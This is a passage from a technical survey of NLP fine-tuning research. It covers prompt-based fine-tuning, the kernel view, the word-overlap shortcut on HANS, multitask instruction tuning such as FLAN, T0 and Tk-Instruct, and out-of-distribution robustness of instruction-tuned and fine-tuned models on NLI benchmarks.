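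The meaning of the label words matters little as well. Raman and colleagues replaced "true" and "false" with "jack" and "john", and the four topics in AG News with four first names. With four templates, accuracy on BoolQ under TextFooler was 42.1%, compared with 42.9% for the proper words. The other three comparisons in this experiment show losses of 0.4 to 1.7 points. With thousands of training examples, the model can learn to connect any word with any label. (With few examples the words can matter, as Le Scao and Rush found on RTE.)

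The template's wording also mattered little for robustness on BoolQ. A gap with no words around it scored 36.1% under TextFooler, and the nonsense template "Ruby emerald ____" scored 36.8%. Both are far above the full classifier head's 28.2%.

Another experiment used vocabulary entries that RoBERTa had never seen in pretraining, so they carry no meaning and add about as many untrained weights as a small random projection. With four templates, the model scored 41.2%, compared with 37.4% for the classifier head without its dense layer. Raman and colleagues attribute this difference to the match between fine-tuning and pretraining.

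The comparison puts the classifier head at a disadvantage because it has no templates to average over. Unused entries lower the four-template model's score by 1.7 points. If they lowered a single-template model's score by the same amount, that model would score about 35.5%, which is below the small classifier head, so the averaging alone could account for the difference.

The match with pretraining has somewhat better support in the sentiment transfer experiments. LPFT, which fits the head first, closed less than a third of the gap between the classifier head and the prompt. It should have closed most of the gap if a badly fitting head were the whole problem. Averaging over templates may have contributed to the gap there too.

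### Fine-tuning as comparison with the training examples

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give a mathematical form to the idea that a prompted model needs only a small change. If training barely moves the weights, the change in the model's output f on an input x is approximately linear in the weights. One step on a training example x′ then changes that output by about

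−η · χ(x′) · K(x, x′), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here χ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, such as the +0.73 for "great" in the earlier film review example. K is the neural tangent kernel, which compares how the outputs for two inputs respond to changes in the weights. If K also stays roughly constant during training, fine-tuning amounts to comparing each new input with the labelled examples, using a similarity measure fixed by pretraining. This could explain why a model with over 100 million weights doesn't overfit badly when fine-tuned on a few dozen examples.

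The theory assumes that the task is "natural" for the pretrained model, meaning that before any fine-tuning, χ shrinks to zero on every example as the model becomes wider. An infinitely wide model would then solve the task perfectly from the prompt alone. A random classifier head can't meet this condition, because its initial outputs are arbitrary at any width. Malladi and colleagues prove that when the task is natural and some technical conditions hold, prompt-based fine-tuning behaves as the kernel describes.

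This predicts that a classifier built from the kernel, without fine-tuning, should perform nearly as well as the fine-tuned model when the prompt is suitable. On SST-2 with K = 64 and a prompt, the kernel scored 89.2% and the fine-tuned RoBERTa-base scored 89.7%. With a classifier head instead, the kernel scored 77.7% and the fine-tuned model 85.6%. Eight of 14 tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour during prompt-based fine-tuning.

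The theory fails on the tasks that matter most for the overlap heuristic. Malladi and colleagues tested a linear approximation of the fine-tuned model:

| RoBERTa-base | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 48.1 | 49.8 |
| Linear approximation, K = 16 | 43.6 | 47.2 |
| Fine-tuned, K = 16 | 56.8 | 64.6 |
| Linear approximation, K = 64 | 55.1 | 56.9 |
| Fine-tuned, K = 64 | 67.9 | 76.9 |

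At K = 16, the kernel approximation did worse than the model before training. At K = 64, it captured about a third of the improvement from fine-tuning on MNLI and a quarter on SNLI. Malladi and colleagues suspect the prompt is the cause, because putting "Maybe" between a premise and a hypothesis produces an ungrammatical sentence. But the zero-shot model was well above chance on both tasks, and the kernel worked on RTE even though the zero-shot model was near chance there. They call the behaviour of entailment tasks a deeper mystery.

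The kernel account would help explain robustness if keeping K fixed also protected the pretrained features, but these experiments measured only ordinary accuracy. Two comparisons suggest that kernel behaviour isn't what makes a model resist adversarial edits. With a bare gap, the kernel no longer matched fine-tuning on sentiment tasks, but the model kept most of its robustness on BoolQ. Malladi and colleagues also fitted their classifier heads before full fine-tuning, as in LPFT. The kernel still did poorly with those heads, whereas LPFT was as robust as a single prompt on BoolQ. The tasks and amounts of data differ, so neither comparison is conclusive.

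Later work has extended the approach to larger models. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses properties of the kernel to predict how well different fine-tuning choices will perform.

### Why the overlap heuristic needs another explanation

A randomly initialized output layer is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to adopt the overlap heuristic. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds no such layer, yet RoBERTa-large lost most of its ability to tell the two halves of HANS apart when fine-tuned this way. When Bandel and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large with a randomly initialized classifier head on all of MNLI, it largely overcame the heuristic.

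A broader version of feature distortion could still contribute. Before training, label words such as "Yes" and "Maybe" only partly fit MNLI. In the linear example, a head that starts halfway to the right value still ends up giving 1.41 instead of 2. Feature distortion would also fit the finding that a penalty on weight changes recovers some of the loss on HANS.

But the linear argument assumes that one rule is correct for both the training and the test data, and that the only problem is that the training data do not cover some directions. Training on MNLI instead rewards reliance on word overlap, a rule that fails on half of HANS. Training only the head on frozen features rewards the same rule, so fitting the head first may not help.

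Trivedi and Koutra (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, offer a more promising explanation: simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest cue that predicts the labels, even when a more complex one is more reliable. They found that feature distortion alone doesn't explain how linear probing, full fine-tuning and linear probing followed by full fine-tuning (LPFT) behave on measures such as robustness and calibration, and that simplicity bias helps to explain the rest. Word overlap is much simpler to detect than entailment, and a model can use it just as easily to fill a blank with "Yes" as to choose a label through a classifier head.

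The kernel formula suggests how this might happen after only 16 examples per class. If the pretrained model treats all pairs with high word overlap as similar, K is large between them. Each training step towards "Yes" on one such pair then also raises "Yes" on the others, including those in HANS where "Yes" is wrong, even if the features don't change. This is only a conjecture, because the linear approximation works badly on MNLI, but researchers could test it by computing K between MNLI entailments and both halves of HANS before fine-tuning.

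## How does multitask instruction tuning work, and what generalization was it built to give?

Multitask instruction tuning is meant to let a model follow instructions for tasks it never trained on. The founding papers tested this by removing every dataset for a task from the training data and testing the model on that task. The gains were often large. T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, scored 81% on RTE without any NLI training, up from 52%, close to chance, before instruction tuning. However, these papers hardly tested whether models resist shortcuts, which is a different ability from doing an unfamiliar task.

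### Turning datasets into instructions

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, built FLAN from LaMDA-PT, a decoder with 137 billion parameters. They sorted 62 public datasets into 12 clusters by task type, such as NLI, translation and sentiment analysis, and wrote ten templates for each dataset. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, used much the same method to build T0 from T5. Volunteers wrote the templates for T0, about eight per training dataset on average.

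If the pair about the managers and the scientist were a training example, three templates might render it like this:

| Instruction | Response to learn |
|---|---|
| If "The managers near the scientist resigned" is true, is it also true that "The scientist resigned"? | Maybe |
| Suppose the managers near the scientist resigned. Can we infer that "The scientist resigned"? Options: yes, maybe, no | Maybe |
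| Write a sentence that may or may not be true if the managers near the scientist resigned. | The scientist resigned. |

The first wording is a T0 template. The second adapts another T0 template and lists the possible answers, as FLAN does for classification tasks. Without the list, a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes". The third is an invented template that reverses the task, as up to three of FLAN's ten templates per dataset did.

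Training mixes examples from all the datasets but limits the influence of the largest. In FLAN, a dataset gets no extra sampling weight for examples beyond the first 3,000, so a dataset with 30,000 examples is sampled as often as one with 3,000, and three times as often as one with 1,000.

The loss normally covers only the response:

L = −(1/n) Σ log P(r_j | prompt, r_1 … r_(j−1))

Here r_1 to r_n are the response's tokens. If "Maybe" is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 20%, the loss is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. The instruction's words affect this probability, but the loss doesn't train the model to predict them.

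### What must be removed for NLI to count as unseen?

To test FLAN on NLI as an unseen task, Wei and colleagues remove the whole cluster of NLI datasets from instruction tuning. If they removed only MNLI, SNLI or RTE would still teach the model to judge entailment. They also remove the paraphrase cluster, which they consider too similar to NLI. Each held-out cluster requires a separately tuned model, so FLAN's published scores come from several models.

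Sanh and colleagues trained a single main model and held out four tasks: NLI, sentence completion, coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to) and word sense disambiguation. They kept paraphrase data in training, arguing that it differs from NLI because a paraphrase requires entailment in both directions, while NLI involves only one. One of them read through ANLI and RTE and found almost no entailment pairs that were also paraphrases.

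This choice matters for tests of the lexical overlap heuristic because T0's paraphrase training data includes PAWS, so PAWS is not an independent challenge set for T0. Training on PAWS also directly teaches a model that two sentences can share their words and differ in meaning. A good HANS score for T0 might therefore come from PAWS rather than from instruction tuning in general.

Sanh and colleagues note that even a strict split between training and evaluation tasks can leak, because question-answering datasets may contain questions that amount to entailment. Leakage can also come from pretraining text. They found matches in T5's pretraining data for about 5% of RTE's hypotheses, but for fewer than 1% of ANLI's.

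Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, applied the design to 1,616 tasks of 76 types. They held out 12 types, containing 154 tasks, for testing and removed any training task built from the same source dataset as a test task. That left 757 training tasks for the English experiments. Their instructions are longer than FLAN's, with task definitions alone averaging 57 words, and usually include solved examples.

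### How well did the models do on unseen tasks?

The table shows zero-shot accuracy on NLI datasets. FLAN's scores are averages over templates, and the scores for T0 and its untuned version are medians. "Untuned" means before instruction tuning.

| Dataset | Chance | LaMDA-PT 137B, untuned | FLAN 137B | T5 11B, untuned | T0 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 33.3 | 39.6 | 47.7 | 32.9 | 44.7 |
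| ANLI, round 2 | 33.3 | 39.9 | 43.9 | 32.9 | 39.4 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33.3 | 39.3 | 47.0 | 33.8 | 42.4 |
| CB | 33.3 | 42.9 | 64.1 | 33.9 | 78.6 |
| RTE | 50.0 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 51.8 | 81.2 |

Both models improved on all five datasets. The CB result is the least reliable, because the validation set has only 56 examples and FLAN's accuracy on it had a standard deviation of 14.7 points across templates.

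FLAN did less well on the larger NLI datasets, averaging 51.1% on MNLI and 43.0% on SNLI. RoBERTa-large, a far smaller model with no instruction tuning, scored 51.1% and 49.7% with a zero-shot prompt in experiments by Utama and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but it still shows that a model can attempt NLI from an instruction and be far from good at it.

Both papers also compared their models with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets. FLAN beat it on 20 of 25, but Wei and colleagues got that count by choosing each template for its accuracy on labelled development data, which is not truly zero-shot by the standard of Perez and colleagues.

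Instruction tuning helped less on tasks that already resembled ordinary text prediction. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks, many of which ask the model to finish a sentence or passage. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task, T0 scored 33.7% with instructions and 57.9% without them.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues measured success with ROUGE-L, which scores how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's output. On 119 unseen English tasks, Tk-Instruct, their tuned 11-billion-parameter T5, scored 62.0. The untuned version scored 30.2, only slightly more than the 28.5 from copying the answer of one of the solved examples in the prompt. InstructGPT, a much larger instruction-tuned model, scored 52.1, and a T5 trained directly on the test tasks scored 74.3.

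The prompts contained two solved examples, so these scores aren't zero-shot. A 3-billion-parameter version scored 45.0 with the definition alone and 54.3 with the definition and two examples. T0 scored only 32.3 on the same benchmark, perhaps because its training instructions were written in a very different style. If so, T0's learned ability to follow instructions transferred poorly to instructions in another style.

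### Which parts of the training matter?

Training on more kinds of task generally improves performance on held-out tasks. Wei and colleagues held out NLI, closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning, then added the other training clusters one at a time. Average accuracy on the held-out clusters rose with nearly every addition and had not levelled off after seven. Only the sentiment cluster added little. Wang, Mishra and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of training tasks brought a similar gain, but that performance levelled off at 64 examples per task.

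T0's results are less consistent. Sanh and colleagues write that increasing the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 raised the median score on all five held-out NLI datasets, but in their full results the median fell on three of them, including RTE, where it dropped from 81.2% to 65.0%. With 55 datasets, all five medians were higher than with 39.

Adding templates also had different effects in the two papers. It made almost no difference to FLAN, while going from one template per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised T0's median accuracy on 8 of 11 datasets. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their templates were more varied.

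To test whether the instructions themselves matter, Wei and colleagues trained models on the same data without them. They trained one model on only the inputs and outputs, and another with the names of the task and dataset in front of each input.

| Training format | Test format | NLI | Reading comprehension | Closed-book QA | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 |
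| Inputs and outputs only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 |
| Names | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 |
| Names | Names | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 |

Instructions clearly helped on three of the four clusters, but not on NLI, where the model trained and tested with names did best. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the tiny CB dataset, on which that model scored 83.9%. Without CB, the averages are 54.3% with names and 54.2% with instructions, so CB does explain the lead, but instructions still gave no advantage on NLI.

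### Did the small models run out of capacity?

The effect of instruction tuning in FLAN depended on model size. Wei and colleagues tested models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Instruction tuning substantially improved performance on unseen tasks for the two largest but reduced it for the three smallest. They suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the small models' capacity, while the larger models had room left to learn the general skill of following instructions.

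The T5 experiments make this explanation doubtful. The 3-billion-parameter T0 scored 64.1% on RTE and 85.1% on StoryCloze, where the model has to pick the right ending for a story, while the untuned 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 51.8% and 48.9%. But the smaller T0 stayed at chance on all three rounds of ANLI.

Tk-Instruct's results are harder to explain with the capacity account. The version based on T5-large (under a billion parameters) was trained on 757 tasks and scored 48.0 on unseen tasks, compared with 30.2 for the untuned 11-billion-parameter model. If 40 tasks could use up the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model, 757 should have far exceeded the capacity of a model a tenth of the size. The solved examples in the prompt may have made these tests easier, but the untuned model's prompts included them too.

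Sanh and colleagues propose two other reasons for the difference. T5 first learned to fill in missing text, which they consider a more effective way to pretrain, and their templates were more diverse. The models' zero-shot ability before tuning may also matter. Untuned T5 was near chance on most of the held-out tasks, so tuning could hardly make it worse. Untuned LaMDA-PT at 137 billion parameters already scored 79.5% on StoryCloze, and if its smaller versions also had useful zero-shot ability, tuning could reduce it.

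In 2022, Chung and colleagues released Flan-T5, which extended the approach to more tasks and smaller models. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, lists five sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters and a training mixture of 1,836 tasks. The mixture drew on the T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions collections and added chain-of-thought data, in which the response includes reasoning steps. The developers evidently didn't regard 8 billion parameters as a minimum, but the fact that they released an 80-million-parameter version doesn't show how well it handles unseen tasks.

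### Three kinds of generalization

A claim that instruction tuning "generalizes" can refer to at least three different tests:

| Generalization to | NLI in the training data? | Test | Ability tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new task | None | Any NLI dataset | Working out the task from its instruction |
| A new dataset for a trained task | MNLI, for example | SNLI or MedNLI | Applying a learned task to text from another source |
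| A challenge set | MNLI, for example | HANS | Doing the task without a shortcut that works on the training data |

The founding papers mainly measured the first kind of generalization. A model that never trained on NLI could not have learned from MNLI's labels that word overlap usually means entailment. It may still have learned the shortcut from pretraining or other tasks, but its score on RTE can't show whether it would rely on the shortcut after training on MNLI.

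FLAN's result on the Wikipedia version of PAWS comes closest to a challenge test. With paraphrase and NLI data removed from training, FLAN averaged 61.5% on PAWS, compared with 72.1% on QQP. The lower PAWS score is consistent with some reliance on word overlap, but Wei and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the errors could have other causes. ANLI is also difficult, but it does not target a single known shortcut.

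Training on a task can also raise accuracy far more than giving the model instructions for it. When Sanh and colleagues added HellaSwag's training data to the mixture, accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 33.7% to 85.8%. Treating the second score as zero-shot performance would greatly overstate the model's ability to handle new tasks.

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, separated the first two kinds more explicitly. They tuned LLaMA-2 and Mistral models on 37 datasets in the style of FLAN, then tested them on datasets from the training mixture, on new datasets for trained tasks, and on one task from a cluster excluded from training. The tuned models tended to do well on the tasks where their base versions did well with solved examples in the prompt.

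They conclude that pretraining limits what instruction-tuned models can do, much as it limits base models. A correlation alone doesn't establish this, because some tasks are harder for every model. If they are right, though, instruction tuning would do little to remove a shortcut that the base model already uses.

### What instruction tuning consists of now

The training data now goes well beyond academic datasets with added templates. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) used three typical collections. LIMA has 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, many of them from online forums. Alpaca-Cleaned has 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Tülu-v2 mixes 326,000 examples from several sources, including a later FLAN collection. Developers often follow instruction tuning with further training, such as reinforcement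 learning or training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Such mixtures make the held-out-cluster design hard to apply. An NLI test measures generalization to a new task only if none of the sources contains NLI, and outsiders often can't check this. Wang, Mishra and colleagues already had this problem with InstructGPT, whose training data was not public.

The usual loss still covers only the response. Chatterjee and colleagues tested a version that also gives some weight to the prompt:

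L = −(λ_p Σ log P(prompt tokens) + λ_r Σ log P(response tokens)) / (number of tokens with non-zero weight)

Setting λ_p to 0 and λ_r to 1 gives the ordinary loss. A small λ_p can have a large effect when responses are short. Suppose an NLI instruction has 25 tokens with an average loss of 3 per token, and the response "Maybe" has a loss of 1.61. With λ_p at 0.2 and λ_r at 1, predicting the prompt's text contributes 15 of the total loss of 16.61, or 90%.

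They trained five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on each of the three collections, using 35 combinations of loss weights. They measured general knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and conversation on five benchmarks. The ordinary loss did not have the best average score in any of the 15 pairings of model and collection. The best weights improved on it by an average of 6.55% in relative terms. They also report that a moderate response weight made models less sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

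These results are weaker than they look. The ordinary loss is only one of 35 settings, so even if all of them were equally good, it would by chance miss first place in all 15 pairings about 65% of the time. Choosing the best setting by its benchmark score also inflates the gain. Nine of the 15 gains were below 5%, but the other six were above 10%, so the benefit may be real for some models and datasets.

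The case for training on the prompt is especially uncertain. Chatterjee and colleagues stress that a non-zero prompt weight was best in 43 of 75 combinations of model, collection and benchmark. Settings that gave the prompt no weight were best in the other 32, though they made up only five of the 35 settings tested. None of the five benchmarks is a challenge set like HANS, so the experiment also doesn't show whether either loss makes a model less reliant on shortcuts.

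## Does instruction tuning improve out-of-distribution performance beyond plain fine-tuning?

No experiment described here shows that instruction tuning by itself makes a model better on out-of-distribution data. Large instruction-tuned models often beat smaller fine-tuned ones on such data, but they also have more parameters and more pretraining. When both models had 3 billion parameters, T5 fine-tuned on one dataset per task beat the instruction-tuned T0 on 12 of 15 out-of-distribution datasets.

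Instruction tuning also doesn't prevent a model from losing out-of-distribution accuracy during later fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two commercial instruction-tuned models, both lost accuracy on ANLI when researchers fine-tuned them on SNLI.

It is easy to confuse four questions here:

- Does an instruction-tuned model, used as it is, do better on new datasets than a model fine-tuned on one dataset for the task?
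- Does the same single-task fine-tuning give better results when it starts from an instruction-tuned model?
- What does single-task fine-tuning do to a model's performance on other tasks, and do prompts limit the damage?
- Can an instruction-tuned model do anything that its base model can't do with solved examples in the prompt?

### When is an unseen dataset really unseen?

Instruction mixtures often contain the same datasets that researchers use as out-of-distribution tests. ANLI, for example, is a new dataset for a model fine-tuned only on MNLI, but it is in-distribution for a model whose instruction tuning included ANLI's training pairs, even if the test pairs are new.

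| Model or mixture | NLI and paraphrase data in the instruction tuning |
|---|---|
| FLAN, full mixture | Includes MNLI, SNLI, ANLI, RTE, CB and PAWS |
| FLAN, version tested on NLI | None |
| T0, main version | PAWS, but no NLI datasets |
| Flan-T5 | FLAN's datasets and many more |
| Tülu-v2 | Part of a later FLAN collection, so probably some NLI |
| LLaMA-2 and Mistral models of Bigoulaeva and colleagues | Includes MNLI and SNLI, but not QNLI |
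| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Not public |

The same "zero-shot" ANLI score can therefore mean different things for T0 and Flan-T5, because Flan-T5 was trained on ANLI while T0 has to infer the task from the instruction.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues tried to measure the effect of this exposure. They tuned four versions of LLaMA-2 13B and tested them on two target NLI datasets, QNLI and MNLI. The first version was trained on the target dataset and all the non-NLI tasks, the second on a different NLI dataset and the same tasks, the third on the non-NLI tasks alone, and the fourth only on text-generation tasks. Accuracy tended to be higher when the training data was closer to the test data, but the trend was not statistically significant. They suspect that two target datasets were too few to establish it.

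Exposure to a dataset during training can greatly improve performance on it, as T0's jump on HellaSwag showed. A gain of a few points on a supposedly new dataset is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the training mixture is public.

### Instruction-tuned models against fine-tuned ones

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BOSS, the benchmark that Nguyen and colleagues later used to test SAFT. The five tasks in BOSS are sentiment analysis, toxicity detection, NLI, question answering and named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organizations in a text).

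They fine-tuned T5 with handwritten templates on every task except named-entity recognition, so most of this comparison is between prompt-based fine-tuning and instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned models were T0 and two much larger OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. The table shows accuracy on NLI, with in-context examples taken from MNLI.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | ContractNLI | WANLI | Average of the last three |
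|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned on MNLI | 89.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 | 63.3 | 45.5 |
| T5 3B, fine-tuned on MNLI | 90.6 | 46.0 | 44.6 | 65.2 | 51.9 |
| T5 3B, zero-shot | 35.4 | 33.5 | 46.3 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| T0 3B, zero-shot | 44.5 | 35.0 | 46.3 | 39.8 | 40.4 |
| text-davinci-003, zero-shot | 69.7 | 48.4 | 37.4 | 52.2 | 46.0 |
| text-davinci-003, in-context examples | 71.2 | 50.9 | 55.3 | 53.3 | 53.2 |
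| gpt-3.5-turbo, zero-shot | 68.8 | 46.8 | 50.8 | 49.0 | 48.9 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, in-context examples | 68.1 | 49.5 | 49.6 | 49.5 | 49.5 |

T0 and T5 3B are the same size and belong to the same model family. Fine-tuning on MNLI gave T5 an average lead of 11.5 points over T0 on the three unfamiliar datasets. Without fine-tuning, T5 was barely behind T0.

Ranking the models by relative drop in accuracy would reverse their order. T0's accuracy is 9% lower on the other datasets than on MNLI, and the fine-tuned T5's is 43% lower. But T0's accuracy had little room to fall, because it was only 44.5% on MNLI.

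T0 outperformed the fine-tuned T5 on three of the 15 out-of-distribution datasets, but two of those wins look accidental. On ContractNLI, T0 and the untuned T5 both scored 46.29%, which suggests that each model gave the same answer to nearly every pair. In toxicity detection, T0 probably labeled nearly everything toxic, since it scored 10.6% on Civil Comments, the training dataset, and 80.9% on an adversarial version of it. The base model LLaMA-7B, with examples in its prompt, scored 89.7% and 20.2% on the same datasets, so it probably labeled almost nothing toxic.

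T0's remaining win was on SearchQA, where it scored 39.6 and T5 scored 34.8. T5's wins on the named-entity datasets are also uninformative, since T0 scored zero on all of them, probably because it couldn't produce the required output. Without those datasets, the fine-tuned T5 still won on nine of 12.

The larger models' advantage depended on how they were prompted. With zero-shot prompts, text-davinci-003 beat the fine-tuned T5 3B on only six of the 15 datasets. With in-context examples, it won on 11, one of them by only 0.1 points. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend large models with in-context examples for out-of-distribution data, and fine-tuned models when the test data resemble the training data.

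On NLI, text-davinci-003 with examples was slightly more accurate than T5 3B on the unfamiliar datasets, but almost 20 points less accurate on MNLI. This may mean it has higher effective robustness, although the study doesn't fit a trend line to confirm it. T5 was still much more accurate on WANLI, whose examples follow difficult patterns found in MNLI. Training on MNLI appears to help most with closely related data.

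The way the benchmark was built also gives the large models an advantage. Yuan and colleagues favoured test sets on which a fine-tuned model's accuracy dropped sharply. After training on Amazon product reviews, T5-large scored 92.7% on IMDb and 89.3% on Yelp, but BOSS includes neither dataset. The sentiment test sets they kept were DynaSent, SemEval and SST, where it scored 47.4%, 49.9% and 75.2%. They also left some datasets out because they wanted the test sets to differ from one another, but choosing datasets on which one model does badly still tends to make other kinds of model look better.

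Size explains part of the remaining gap. Moving from T5-large to T5 3B raised accuracy on ANLI by 9.8 points, while none of the five robustness methods that Yuan and colleagues tested on T5-large raised it by more than 0.4. Text-davinci-003 differs from T5 in size, pretraining and instruction tuning, so its lead can't be attributed to any one of them.

The advantage of in-context examples over fine-tuning also does not necessarily hold within a single model. Mosbach and colleagues found that the two approaches generalized similarly to challenge sets when the model and the number of examples were the same.

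BOSS may also help explain when fine-tuning hurts. Yuan and colleagues varied model size, training time, the amount of data and the number of trainable weights. As MNLI accuracy rose, ANLI accuracy first fell and then recovered. They suspect that moderately capable models pick up shortcuts such as word overlap, and that better ones learn to ignore them. This fits the idea that RoBERTa-large's HANS score falls and then recovers as the training set grows. But ANLI doesn't test word overlap directly, and the ANLI scores stayed between about 28% and 38%, close to the chance level of 33%.

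### Is an instruction-tuned model a better starting point?

The direct way to answer this question would be to fine-tune T5 and Flan-T5 on the same dataset and compare their accuracy on other datasets for the same task. None of the studies described here reports that comparison.

The closest evidence comes from adversarial tests by Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in which Flan-T5 was usually easier to attack than T5 after fine-tuning on IMDb. ModernBERT-Large-Instruct's results are more encouraging, but only on standard benchmarks.

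Even if Flan-T5 clearly outperformed T5, the result would be hard to interpret. Flan-T5's instruction mixture includes RTE, so fine-tuning it on RTE would partly repeat earlier training. If the researcher fine-tuned both models on MNLI and tested them on ANLI, Flan-T5 would already have been trained on both datasets, while T5 might not have been trained on either.

A cleaner experiment would use three copies of one base model:

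1. One copy trains on an instruction mixture that contains no NLI or paraphrase data.
2. Another trains on the same examples without the instructions.
3. The last gets no extra training.

The researcher would then fine-tune all three copies on MNLI and compare them on HANS and ANLI at equal MNLI accuracy. A difference between the first two would show the effect of the instructions, and a difference between the last two would show the effect of the extra examples.

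No study described here compares the out-of-distribution performance of instruction tuning and plain fine-tuning while holding the model, the training data and the exposure to NLI fixed. Wei and colleagues came closest when they tested FLAN's training format and found that instructions gave no advantage on NLI. But they tested NLI as an unseen task and did not fine-tune any of the models on it afterwards.

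### What NLI training does to instruction-tuned models

In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models that were already instruction-tuned, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 10,000 SNLI pairs through the companies' fine-tuning services. For comparison, they trained RoBERTa and DeBERTa on all of the roughly 550,000 SNLI pairs.

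The out-of-distribution tests fall into two groups. The harder group contains the three rounds of ANLI, WANLI, a set of implied entailments, and COPA-NLI, which covers causes and effects. The easier group contains MNLI, SciTail, a fact-checking dataset, and the other pairs from the implied-entailment collection.

| Model | SNLI | ANLI, round 1 | ANLI, round 2 | ANLI, round 3 | Harder group | Easier group |
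|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, all of SNLI | 92.6 | 42.9 | 29.4 | 28.3 | 42.6 | 76.9 |
| DeBERTa-large, all of SNLI | 93.1 | 53.2 | 41.5 | 37.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, before fine-tuning | 85.0 | 77.0 | 63.9 | 58.3 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 10,000 SNLI pairs | 92.5 | 66.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, before fine-tuning | 82.4 | 79.7 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
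| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 10,000 SNLI pairs | 92.6 | 72.7 | 64.1 | 61.5 | 65.9 | 81.4 |

Before fine-tuning, newer models score higher on ANLI than FLAN did in 2021, when it stayed below 48% on all three rounds. Some of the improvement could come from training on ANLI itself, which has been public since 2020. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that the commercial models may have trained on some of the test datasets.

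Fine-tuning raised SNLI accuracy by 7 to 10 points and lowered accuracy on every round of ANLI. The average for the harder group fell by about 5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11 for Gemini. On the easier group, GPT-4o-mini lost about 3 points and Gemini gained 2.

The size of these losses is uncertain. Each original model saw three solved examples and reasoned step by step before answering. The fine-tuned models had trained on labelled pairs, so they presumably answered directly. The drop may therefore reflect both harm from training and the loss of step-by-step reasoning. A fair test would also need scores for the original models answering directly.

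The grouping also makes GPT-4o-mini's loss look slightly larger. A dataset counts as "harder" if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scores below 70% on it. The first round of ANLI qualifies only because fine-tuning lowered the model's score on it from 77% to 66%. Without that round, the average loss is about 4 points instead of 5.

Accuracy can also drop for reasons other than the model learning a shortcut. Gemini's accuracy on implied entailments fell from 85.1% to 58.8%, while GPT-4o-mini's hardly changed. SNLI's annotators may have defined entailment more strictly than the people who wrote the implied-entailment set. If so, a model that learned SNLI's standard would score lower on that set without becoming worse at understanding the sentences.

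#### The closest test to HANS

COPA-NLI can be used to detect whether a model ignores word order. An example in its style has the premise "The pavement was wet" and the hypothesis "'It had rained' is a more likely cause of this than 'The shop had closed'". Every item appears again with the two causes swapped and the opposite label. Both versions contain the same words, so a model that ignores their order scores 50%.

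GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 63.6% to 56.2% after fine-tuning on SNLI, and to 50.1% after fine-tuning on MNLI instead. Gemini's score fell from 92.3% to 75.8% after fine-tuning on SNLI. These results are consistent with greater reliance on word overlap, but GPT-4o-mini would also score 50% if it gave the same answer to every unfamiliar comparison. Separate scores for the two labels could rule that out.

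The study doesn't include HANS, and no study described here reports HANS scores for the same instruction-tuned model before and after NLI fine-tuning. The 2026 results for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B cover only the fine-tuned models.

#### How much training does the damage take?

Much of the loss appeared with the smallest training set. GPT-4o-mini's average on the harder group was 59.7% after training on 5,000 SNLI pairs and 59.6% after both 10,000 and 20,000. Its average on the easier group fell more gradually, from 81.0% to 79.2%, mostly because of SciTail.

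Training on MNLI hurt performance on the easier datasets less than training on SNLI did. GPT-4o-mini scored 85.6% on SciTail afterwards, slightly above its score before fine-tuning. Its average on the harder datasets was 56.8%, even lower than after training on SNLI. Training data from several genres, like MNLI's, may help on easier new datasets but not on harder ones.

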